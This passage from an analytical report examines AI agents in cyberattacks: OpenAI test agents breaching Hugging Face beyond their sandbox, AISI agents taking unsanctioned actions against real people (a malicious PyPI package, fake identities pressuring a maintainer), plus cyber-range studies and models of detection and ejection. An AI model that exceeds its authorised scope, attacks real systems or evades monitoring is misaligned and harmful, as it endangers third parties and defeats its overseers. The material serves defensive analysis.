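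The low rating makes sense if the system assessed each event separately. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an initial post-mortem, writes for the security training organisation SANS that the scouting appeared as weak signals, each too minor to pass on to a responder. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

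Each of the thousands of failed actions gave the defenders a chance to notice the intruder, but together they made the successful actions harder to find. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". More failures therefore raise the attacker's risk only if the defender can connect them.

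The agents' behaviour was not new. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules already cover the kinds of action the agents took. Elastic has a commercial interest in saying so, but its claim fits the other accounts, in which the difficulty was judging the warnings.

OpenAI had warnings too, on the network the agents were working from. Its technical report describes three alerts and what its staff did about each.

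| Date | What raised the alert | What responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep for open ports, the entry points for network connections | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed under heavy agent activity | Found that agents had taken control of it, took it offline and revoked their credentials |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to systems that manage identities | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

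On 27 June, the recording, the alert and the examination all worked, and the responders correctly identified the source. The process failed at the decision stage, and the agents carried on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

Part of the problem was that information did not reach the people who needed it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages in a way nobody had intended. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant this was. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face break-in, nine days after it began and a week after it ended.

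### False alarms from ordinary agents

The activity that the responders saw on 27 June came from an authorised test. Companies face a milder form of this problem whenever their employees use AI coding agents, because some of the agents' actions resemble an attack.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of data from June 2026 on cases in which coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules meant to block attackers on customers' Windows computers. Measured by the number of machines, 56.2% of these blocks involved access to credentials and 28.8% involved running programs or commands.

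In one case, a tool that lets an agent operate a web browser decrypted the browser's stored login data. Sophos thinks this was almost certainly harmless, but the rule exists to prevent theft of such data. In another, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website, and the security software blocked it. Over the next ten minutes, the agent tried several variations and then a different tool, which the software also blocked.

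Switching methods after a block used to be good evidence of a human intruder, since a simple script fails when it is blocked. Sophos now says that harmless agents routinely switch methods too. The percentages show each type's share of the blocks, not how often an agent causes one. Sophos also says the shift is not yet large.

Loosening detection rules that coding agents set off can lower q, because the rules then raise fewer alerts about real attackers. Leaving them unchanged can also lower q, because staff may not have time to read all the extra alerts. Sophos has narrowed one rule, which is more than five years old, because coding agents kept setting it off. It thinks other rules should stay as they are because the behaviour they detect is risky whoever is responsible.

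False alarms can help the attacker considerably. Suppose a security team receives 200 alerts a day and can examine 100, which gives the 50% in the example at the start. If coding agents add 200 false alarms a day and the team picks alerts at random, the chance that it examines a given alert falls to 25%. Even if the attacker changes nothing, q halves to about 3.4% and the ceiling on the attacker's success rises from 13% to 23%.

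Defensive software could examine every alert and respond at once, but its mistakes would affect the company it protects. Recorded Future points out that indiscriminate blocking can disrupt legitimate work, while an attacking system can fail thousands of times without harming its own operation.

Suppose a wrong block costs a company $500 in lost work and a correct one prevents $100,000 of damage. If one alert in 1,000 is genuine, blocking on all 1,000 saves $100,000 and costs almost $500,000. If one in 100 is genuine, it saves $1 million for about the same cost. The company should therefore automate the response to the more accurate kinds of alert and have people judge the rest. If blocks were easy to reverse and a wrong one cost only $50, blocking would save money overall even when one alert in 1,000 was genuine.

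Decoys can produce more accurate alerts. A fake password or server has no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. In the SANS article, Lee recommends deploying decoys widely, arguing that AI agents cannot easily tell them from real credentials and servers. Legitimate coding agents may make these alerts somewhat less reliable, since Sophos's data show that some of them also go through stored credentials.

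### How quickly a response has to come

An accurate alert does not hinder the current attack if defenders respond after the attacker has reached its goal. Defenders can have very little time to respond.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, after failing several times to obtain what it needed to open an account. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour.

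An hour is fast compared with the other incidents, but the package had already run on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. According to Anthropic's follow-up, the model obtained that company's credentials and used them to reach further into its infrastructure, including a database. Removing the package prevented more installations but could not by itself cancel the credentials the model already had.

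According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents inside Hugging Face went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. On Saturday 11 July, noze reports, they took 7,677 actions, an average of 320 an hour, and at 22:43 UTC they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights on several clusters. Hugging Face's security team cut off their network access on Monday 13 July.

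At 320 actions an hour, even a short delay by the defender helps the attacker. If only one action in 1,000 advanced the intrusion, the agents would still make progress about every three hours. CyberScoop, a trade publication, describes a breach as a race between attack and response, in which human approval steps slow the defender. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

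An incident at AISI drew a faster response, though it came from the people running the agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems on the morning of 28 July 2026. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines.

They then examined all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models. In 10 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The activity began on 25 July, so the agents had up to three days before anyone stopped them. AISI says that monitoring the test as it ran could have caught them sooner.

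A criminal would not shut down their own agents, so the one-hour response and OpenAI's decision to stop its tests on 20 July are weak evidence of how quickly a victim would react. Without an operator willing to intervene, an attack would continue until the target or one of the attacker's service providers stopped it.

In AISI's most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. This defence did not depend on logs or alerts, because the code could not enter the project until a person approved it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

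The agents' attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it says that several attempts failed only narrowly, because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A maintainer's refusal also sets the attacker back little. The attacker may have to abandon an identity, but it can make the same proposal to another project unless the maintainer warns others.

### Detection and adaptation

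Detection and adaptation affect the attacker differently. Detection is noticing an attack, and adaptation is changing something so that the next attempt is less likely to work. Either can happen without the other. For example, OpenAI's staff detected the agents on 27 June and changed nothing. A company that installs a routine update may close the flaw an attacker was about to use without knowing about the attacker.

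A defender who detects the attacker may eject them, which counts towards q. If the defender adapts, this instead lowers p, and it can do so for every attacker who relies on the same weakness. If the adaptation also makes an exploit useless against other targets, it adds to L, the attacker's loss when a defender stops the campaign.

OpenAI responded to the alert of 5 July more by changing its defenses than by removing the agents. Over two days, its staff removed a shared credential from new test runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and reported the flaw to the software's developer, whose patch could protect other customers. The agents lost one exploit, but tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were again reaching systems that were meant to be off limits.

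Ejecting an attacker may also only delay it if the clean-up is incomplete. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service. These agents ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. To stop a campaign permanently, a defender has to revoke everything the attacker has collected, including things the defender may not know were taken.

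Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them.

But the agents had reached what they were looking for by the time Hugging Face cut them off. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the finding that they accessed five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the benchmark tasks and their solutions. In the model's terms, they had collected V before the response. They lost a foothold, some credentials and a few exploits, which would matter only to an attacker who wanted to return or use the same methods elsewhere.

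The intrusion provides a very rough estimate of q. The agents took about 12,700 of the recorded actions between 11 July and the end of the campaign on 13 July and were ejected once, which suggests a q of about 0.008%. In the earlier example, an attacker with p = 1% needed a q of about 0.05% or lower for a 95% chance of success. If q had been 7%, the agents would have had about a 0.1% chance of lasting 100 actions.

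A single intrusion cannot establish a general rate, and some of those actions took place outside Hugging Face's network. The chance of ejection was probably not constant either, since evidence builds up as an intruder keeps acting. But even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, q would be about 0.08%, still far below 7%.

The failures may have harmed the defender more than the attacker. Lee writes in the SANS article that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the responders could not tell scattered benchmark code from real malware. Hosted AI models also refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

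An attacker can also face consequences after the campaign is over. Investigators can extract indicators, such as addresses and file fingerprints, share them with other organisations, and try to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

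These consequences depend on identifying the attacker. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents. The connection to OpenAI emerged four days later, after OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which a criminal would have had no reason to do. By then, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might have made the connection themselves.

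## Experiments with agents in defended and undefended networks

Researchers can run the same attack with and without a defender on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks and defence. This lets them separate the defender's effect from the difficulty of the network. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face intrusion with a faster response team to see whether it would have ended differently.

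### Ranges without defenders

AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network from scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

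A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a range centred on industrial systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so some of the improvement between the two versions could be luck.

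These ranges test the live stages of an attack under conditions closer to offline search. AISI explains that experts build the vulnerabilities into a chain that starts after the attacker has entered the network, and that every attempt begins on a fresh copy. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would need three or four attempts on average, but a victim's network doesn't reset between attempts. The agents also faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

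A defender could greatly lower the score. If each step carried a 2% risk of ejection, an intruder would last 32 steps only 52% of the time, and six successes in ten would fall to about three.

### A hardened range with nobody responding

In April, AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has some of these features. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows domains for its office, management and research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic and endpoint protection. The goal was to obtain the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator, and AISI planted no route to it.

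Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, at the 95% confidence level. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

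The endpoint protection ran automatically, with no security team or AI system to respond to incidents. In the terms used for live attacks, the software could lower p by blocking an action, but q stayed near zero because nobody examined the alerts and ejected the attacker.

Several other conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly on the simulated machines. A router error let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, though without any passwords. But the network had none of the neglected old systems that make many real companies easier to attack.

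The two successful models have the same perfect score, but they would probably perform very differently against a defender. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. On an undefended network, the slower model is only more expensive. But if a security team had a 5% chance of ejecting the intruder each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would last through a median run 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra only 11%.

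Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that he expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time.

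Evaluators also use "hardened" for different levels of protection. GPT-6 Astra solved the hardened Zero Energy range every time, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI uses the word in its threshold for "Critical" cyber capability, which a model can meet by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI doesn't specify in the threshold whether anyone is defending the target during the attack.

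### Adding an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Opus 4.6 to attack the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could read logs, change passwords, add firewall rules, stop programs and isolate machines. It had the administrator passwords, while the attacker had to work out what was on the network.

The researchers first ran hour-long sessions on two fairly simple networks. They hid pieces of text, called flags, on the machines and counted how many the attacker found under three defensive arrangements.

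| Arrangement | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine achieved little because the attacker could go around it. On the smaller network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker used the same flaw on the server next to it.

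Defenders stopped the attacker completely when they covered every machine, and one central defender did this at a much lower cost than many separate ones. On the larger network, a central defender running on Opus 4.6 cost $1.31, while 30 separate ones cost $63.

The defenders on the larger network succeeded by making every server's firewall refuse connections by default, so nobody could reach the servers. A company that did this to its website would block its customers as well as the attacker. The researchers scored only the flags, so the defenders lost no points for cutting off useful services.

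These sessions also barely test how well a defender responds to an intrusion, because the defenders closed the openings before there was much of an intrusion to detect. Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15 minutes to secure the machines, while the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag when there was no defender.

### More complex networks and a weaker defender

The researchers then used two ranges that were more complex, both from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. One simulates an enterprise network. The other, described as military, simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with separate firewalls. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. It used Opus 4.6 in some runs and, in others, alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own hardware.

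| Range | Defender | Session length | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| Military | None | 10 h 05 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 22 h 18 min | All 15, and one outside the original plan |
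| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% comes from the enterprise range, where the attacker took 6 machines with a defender and 11 without. Their summary omits the runs with a defender on a single machine, and the run in which alias2-mini lost as many machines as were lost with no defender.

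Even the 55% figure is uncertain, because one of the undefended attackers also took only 6 machines. Workstation crashes had limited that attacker, so the comparison is imperfect, but one run on each side is too few to separate the defender's effect from ordinary variation.

The attacker still gained control of the enterprise domain when Opus 4.6 defended it. The defender had changed every domain password but left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands used to change the domain passwords. The attacker read an administrator's new password there. The session lasted almost three times as long as the successful undefended one, but the attacker had copied the domain's scrambled passwords after about four and a half hours.

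On the same range, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with roughly two hours for Opus 4.6. But alias2-mini changed no domain passwords, left the monitoring system's defaults in place, and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour. Its early alert made no measurable difference because the agent didn't close the route the attacker was using.

On the military range, strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both in place from the start, kept the attacker out. The Opus 4.6 defender appears to have responded well. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent the next six hours failing to get back in. But alias2-mini got an equally good result even though it put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network, and never detected the attack.

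### Twenty more runs

In June 2026, many of the same researchers published *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a larger set of experiments on the two ranges. They wanted to know whether investigators could still tell hacking groups apart if the groups all used AI. They had Opus 4.6 imitate five state-linked groups, each against both defender models on both ranges, for a total of 20 runs.

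The researchers counted all ten runs on the enterprise range as successes for the attacker, which took over between 2 and 12 machines per run, and all ten on the military range as successful defences or stalemates. If the choice of range had made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 90,000 times.

The split in the results is less clear than it looks, because the researchers scored similar outcomes differently. In one enterprise run, the defender limited the attacker to two firewalls, and the researchers counted this as a win for the attacker. In one military run, the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and they counted this as a marginal defence.

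The enterprise runs show how little early detection helped.

| Group imitated | First detection by Opus 4.6 | Machines lost | First detection by alias2-mini | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 6 | 8 min | 12 |
| APT29 | 2 h 1 min | 3 | 35 min | 6 |
| APT41 | 21 min | 4 | Never | 11 |
| APT44 | 49 min | 2 | 2 h | 10 |
| Lazarus | Never | 8 | Never | 10 |

The run with the fastest detection also had the heaviest loss. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the most useful thing a defender did was change the default passwords on its security tools. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's system for managing machines and used it to send commands. These commands looked like normal administration, so a network traffic alert would not have revealed them.

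The defender's work sometimes helped the attacker. In the APT28 run against Opus 4.6, the script that the defender used to secure workstations left a readable password in a temporary folder, and the attacker found it.

### Hardening or response?

The two studies show that a prepared defender can stop an attacker, but they don't show how much the defender gains by responding to an attack. Hardening a network before an attack lowers p, and ejecting intruders raises q. On the enterprise and military ranges, the same defender did both, with a 30-minute head start on the hardening.

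An experiment could separate the effects of hardening and response by running each network in four conditions: with no defender, with hardening alone, with response alone, and with both. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from runs in which one part of the defense failed. On the enterprise range, alias2-mini detected the attacker quickly but hardened little, and lost 11 machines. On the military range, it neither detected the attacker nor hardened the network to any useful degree, and lost no machines. Both results suggest that p mattered more than q.

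Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give the defender's head start as a limitation, since a real intruder may already be inside when the defence begins. They also think their results overestimate how well defenders detect attacks, because the attacking agent scanned and guessed passwords noisily despite being told to be stealthy. In one run, the defender counted 6,192 login attempts.

Newer models may not be much better at avoiding detection. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had a 52% success rate on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's success rate in simulated network attacks was 100%, up from Sol's 94%.

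Long sessions cause another problem for an agent on a watched network. After about eight hours, the attacking agent's record of its work approached the model's context limit, and the software shortened it. This removed passwords and scouting results, so the agent rescanned machines. Each repeated scan gives the defender another chance to detect the agent.

### Did the military runs last long enough?

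The June attackers had about five and a half hours on a range that, when undefended, had taken an attacker roughly 48 hours over several sessions to take over. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would not have changed the results. They say the enterprise runs were decided within two or three hours, and that well before the end the military attackers had run out of workable routes and kept repeating their scans.

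The answer is reasonable for the enterprise range but weaker for the military one. In April, the first undefended session on the military range ended after 4 hours 10 minutes with only three firewalls taken. The attacker later cracked a shared administrator password, which opened six more machines at once. An agent that seems stuck may need only one such discovery to make progress, so someone who had stopped after the first session might have wrongly concluded that the network could hold out without a defender.

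The zeros on the military range should therefore be compared with the three machines taken in that first session, rather than the 16 taken in the longest one. This makes the defender's apparent effect much smaller. The effect may still be real, since attackers facing a defender didn't even take the firewalls in most runs, but one short undefended session is a weak baseline.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the result to the military range's division into isolated segments, and argue that such segmentation protects better than real-time detection. But they compared only two networks, which also differed in their passwords and default settings. Ten attacks on each network show that one is harder for this attacker, but not which difference makes it harder.

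All the attacks also used Opus 4.6, which is much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Both Astra models got through Zero Energy every time even though it also had separate domains, although the router error let them bypass part of the separation. They might get through the military range too.

The lead researchers in both studies work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and alias2-mini. Three co-authors of the first study and one of the second work for CYBER RANGES. The researchers reported alias2-mini's failures in detail but attributed them more to its instructions than to its ability. Independent researchers would need to repeat the runs with better instructions to test that explanation.

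### Commercial security software

The ranges in both studies used open-source security tools, but most large companies buy EDR products that can automatically block an account or isolate a machine. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) built a framework for testing agents that configure such a product, Microsoft Defender XDR. Their lab had eight machines, and the attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing system sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. Two AI models chose the protective settings between attacks, and the researchers ran 20 attacks in all.

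In early trials, alerts left over from one attack raised the product's risk ratings for the machines, so it cut off later attacks sooner. It restricted accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions, so several tests in a row produced almost no results. To get a fair test, the researchers had to clear the old alerts and release the isolated machines after every run.

A real attacker can't do this cleaning unless it already controls the security system, so each failed attempt on a network may raise q for the next one.

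The number of automatic containment events rose from 111 to 991 between two baseline attacks on 18 and 20 May, even though the product's settings hadn't changed. Some of the increase may reflect leftover alerts, since the researchers introduced a full clean-up only later. Nearly all of the containment applied to the first account that NodeZero used, and the attacker's other accounts kept working.

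In the first and last attack of each trial, the product detected between 86% and 100% of the recorded events but prevented at most about 15%, and in some attacks none. The blocks could also be misleading, because one rule meant to stop password theft fired 55 times, mostly on harmless Windows activity.

A security team could still act on activity that the software detected but did not block, if the team found the alerts in time. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

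The test covered one product in one small lab, and Horizon3.ai has an interest in showing that its attacking tool gets past other companies' defences. Prinos and Brush present the framework, rather than the block rates, as their main result. Their finding that accumulated alerts stopped the tool is the least likely to reflect well on their company.

### A live university network

ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating agents, carried out a penetration test (an attack meant to find weaknesses for the owner to fix) on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite the trial and say that ARTEMIS outperformed 9 of the 10 human participants.

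That ranking is evidence of skill on a large, real network, but it doesn't measure how much a failed action sets an attacker back. ARTEMIS could have beaten the same nine people whether the university blocked every participant it noticed or none. Defenders who know about a test may also allow suspicious actions they would normally block, which makes q lower than it would be for a real intruder. To estimate q from such a trial, researchers would need to count both the actions defenders stopped and those they noticed but chose to allow.

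## Live attacks spread over many targets

An attacker that will accept any victim loses little when one target ejects it, because it can move on to another organisation. How well this works depends on whether failing against one target also lowers the attacker's chances against the others.

### Twenty targets instead of one

In the earlier example of a live attack, the attacker had a 17% chance, or one in six, of succeeding before the defender permanently removed it. Suppose it attacks 20 organisations with the same odds, and the outcome at each doesn't affect the others. The probability that all 20 remove it in time is (5/6)^20, or about 3%, so it succeeds against at least one 97% of the time, and against 3.3 on average.

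Now suppose that any detection ends the whole campaign, perhaps because every attack runs through one server and the first defender to notice gets the hosting company to close it. The attacker's chance of succeeding somewhere before anyone detects it is still 17%, whether it has 20 targets or 20,000.

Most campaigns lie between these extremes. Let a be the chance of success against one target and s the chance that an ejection there ends the campaign everywhere. With N targets, the chance of at least one victim is

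[a/(a + (1 − a)s)] × [1 − ((1 − a)(1 − s))^N].

This is the formula for repeated actions on one live network, with whole targets in place of actions. If the attacker continues after each success, its average number of victims can't exceed a/((1 − a)s), no matter how many targets are on its list.

| Chance that an ejection ends the campaign | At least one victim among 20 targets | Average victims, 20 targets | Average victims, 600 targets |
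|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 3.3 | 100 |
| 1% | 93% | 3.1 | 20 |
| 5% | 79% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 17% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An attacker that needs only one victim can tolerate a fair amount of shared failure, but one that wants hundreds can't. At 5%, increasing the number of targets from 20 to 600 adds fewer than two victims on average.

If ejection from one target doesn't hurt an attacker's chances at others, and targets never run out, the risk of ejection hardly matters. An attacker whose actions each have a 1% chance of success averages 10 victims per 1,000 actions, however often defenders eject it. The bolder actions from the earlier example, with twice the chance of success and three times the chance of ejection, would average 20. But if 5% of ejections end the campaign, the bolder attacker averages 2.7 victims before the campaign ends, compared with 4.0 for the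 cautious attacker.

Attackers already seem to be giving up stealth for speed. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google's threat analysts saying that AI attack frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". The frameworks leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch.

Having many targets also helps an attacker who doesn't know how their software is set up. The browser exploit in the earlier example had a 19% chance of working on one target, and repeating it barely helped. Against 20 targets whose versions and settings vary independently, it would have a 98.5% chance of working at least once. But if one IT provider updated all 20 together, the exploit could fail on all of them even if no defender noticed anything. Its chance of working at least once could then not exceed 40%, the chance that the targets still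 had the old version.

### How one failure spreads

An attack that relies on a single exploit is the most vulnerable to failing against all its targets at once. Google says it may have prevented a wide-scale attack by discovering the exploit the attacker planned to use. Guessing weak passwords doesn't require an exploit, so this kind of discovery wouldn't stop it.

Shared infrastructure creates a similar risk. The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written news, summarises Google's account of an espionage group that had compromised at least 53 organisations in 42 countries. Google Cloud lists the operation in its security bulletin as GRIDTIDE. The group's malware received its instructions through Google Sheets, which made the traffic look ordinary but left the group dependent on Google. The group lost a great deal at once when Google closed all the cloud resources that the attackers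 controlled, but by then it had already broken into those organisations.

Providers of AI models can also close accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The cost of a ban to the attacker depends on the price of a replacement. According to Help Net Security, underground shops resell stolen model access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its 32-step range, and that many would cost $10 to $2,500 at those prices.

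Stolen access to a model may not last long. In one case, a botnet made millions of model calls in about 24 hours before its stolen credentials stopped working. But the account's owner pays for the calls, so the attacker loses little beyond what it paid for the access.

Shared indicators affect a campaign only once other defenders receive and use them. Suppose every detection reaches all other targets after a day and stops the attacks there. An attacker that can finish five targets in that day has a 60% chance of at least one victim, and one that can finish 20 has the full 97%. A fast attacker can therefore have the same chance of success as if failures were independent, even when defenders share everything they learn.

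Official warnings can take much longer than a day. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing tool that runs on AI agents. Attackers had been using it against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August.

### Four campaigns

Investigators have described several campaigns in enough detail to compare them with these calculations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who broke into FortiGate firewalls, a common brand.

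Google reported a mass theft of credentials in September 2026, which Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a notice about a rise in attacks by AI agents, which UA.News covers in *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

| Campaign | Targets | Successes | How it came to light | Cost of failure to the attacker |
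|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, September 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" | Anthropic detected the misuse of its model | Claude accounts; warnings to victims and authorities |
| Firewalls, January to February 2026 | Not reported | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | Amazon found the attacker's exposed server | Time on each failed target; after discovery, shared indicators |
| Credential theft, spring 2026 | Not reported | Thousands of credentials | Google's incident responders investigated a hijacked cloud network | Not reported |
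| UK incidents, from September 2026 | Not reported | Several incidents, with break-ins and disruption | Organisations reported them | Not reported |

If "a handful" means five, the espionage group succeeded against one target in six, which matches the invented 17% only by coincidence. The targets were not independent, because every attack relied on accounts at one company. Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so each additional target probably made the group more likely to lose access to Claude for all of them.

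After the discovery, Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them, so the activity did not all stop at once. It also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some victims, and those teams may not have needed Claude to continue.

The group needed little extra labour to attack more targets. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, agents worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If each four-hour run needed ten minutes of review, one reviewer could keep up with 24 targets at once. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so people had to check its successes, which added work for each target beyond the agents' running time.

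In the firewall campaign, attacks on different targets were much closer to independent. The attacker scanned the internet for management login pages and tried commonly reused passwords. It exploited no flaw in the firewalls, so a failed login revealed nothing valuable. Inside victims' networks, the attacker recorded in its own notes that it repeatedly failed against patched services, closed ports and systems its chosen exploits didn't fit. AWS says that when a target was hard to breach, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

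AWS lists two internet addresses that the attacker used, both active from the first day of the campaign to the last, more than five weeks later. Some victims or failed targets may have blocked the addresses on their own networks, but none put them out of use. If the attacker broke into one target in six, an average of 600 victims would require s to be about one in 3,000, and a lower success rate would require a smaller s. This estimate is rough because nobody has published the number of firewalls the attacker tried, and one organisation sometimes owned several of the devices.

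The count of 600 devices also overstates what the attacker achieved. The attacker took complete password databases from some organisations and targeted their backup systems, often a step towards ransomware, but AWS does not report any extortion. At one victim, the attacker concluded that the important systems were "well-protected". Having many targets made it easy to break in somewhere, but helped much less with the later stages of the attack.

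The attacker's worst failure was leaving attack plans, victims' data and the source code of its tools on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon found them. Amazon shared indicators with its partners but warned that the indicators had limited value, because the attacker relied on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use.

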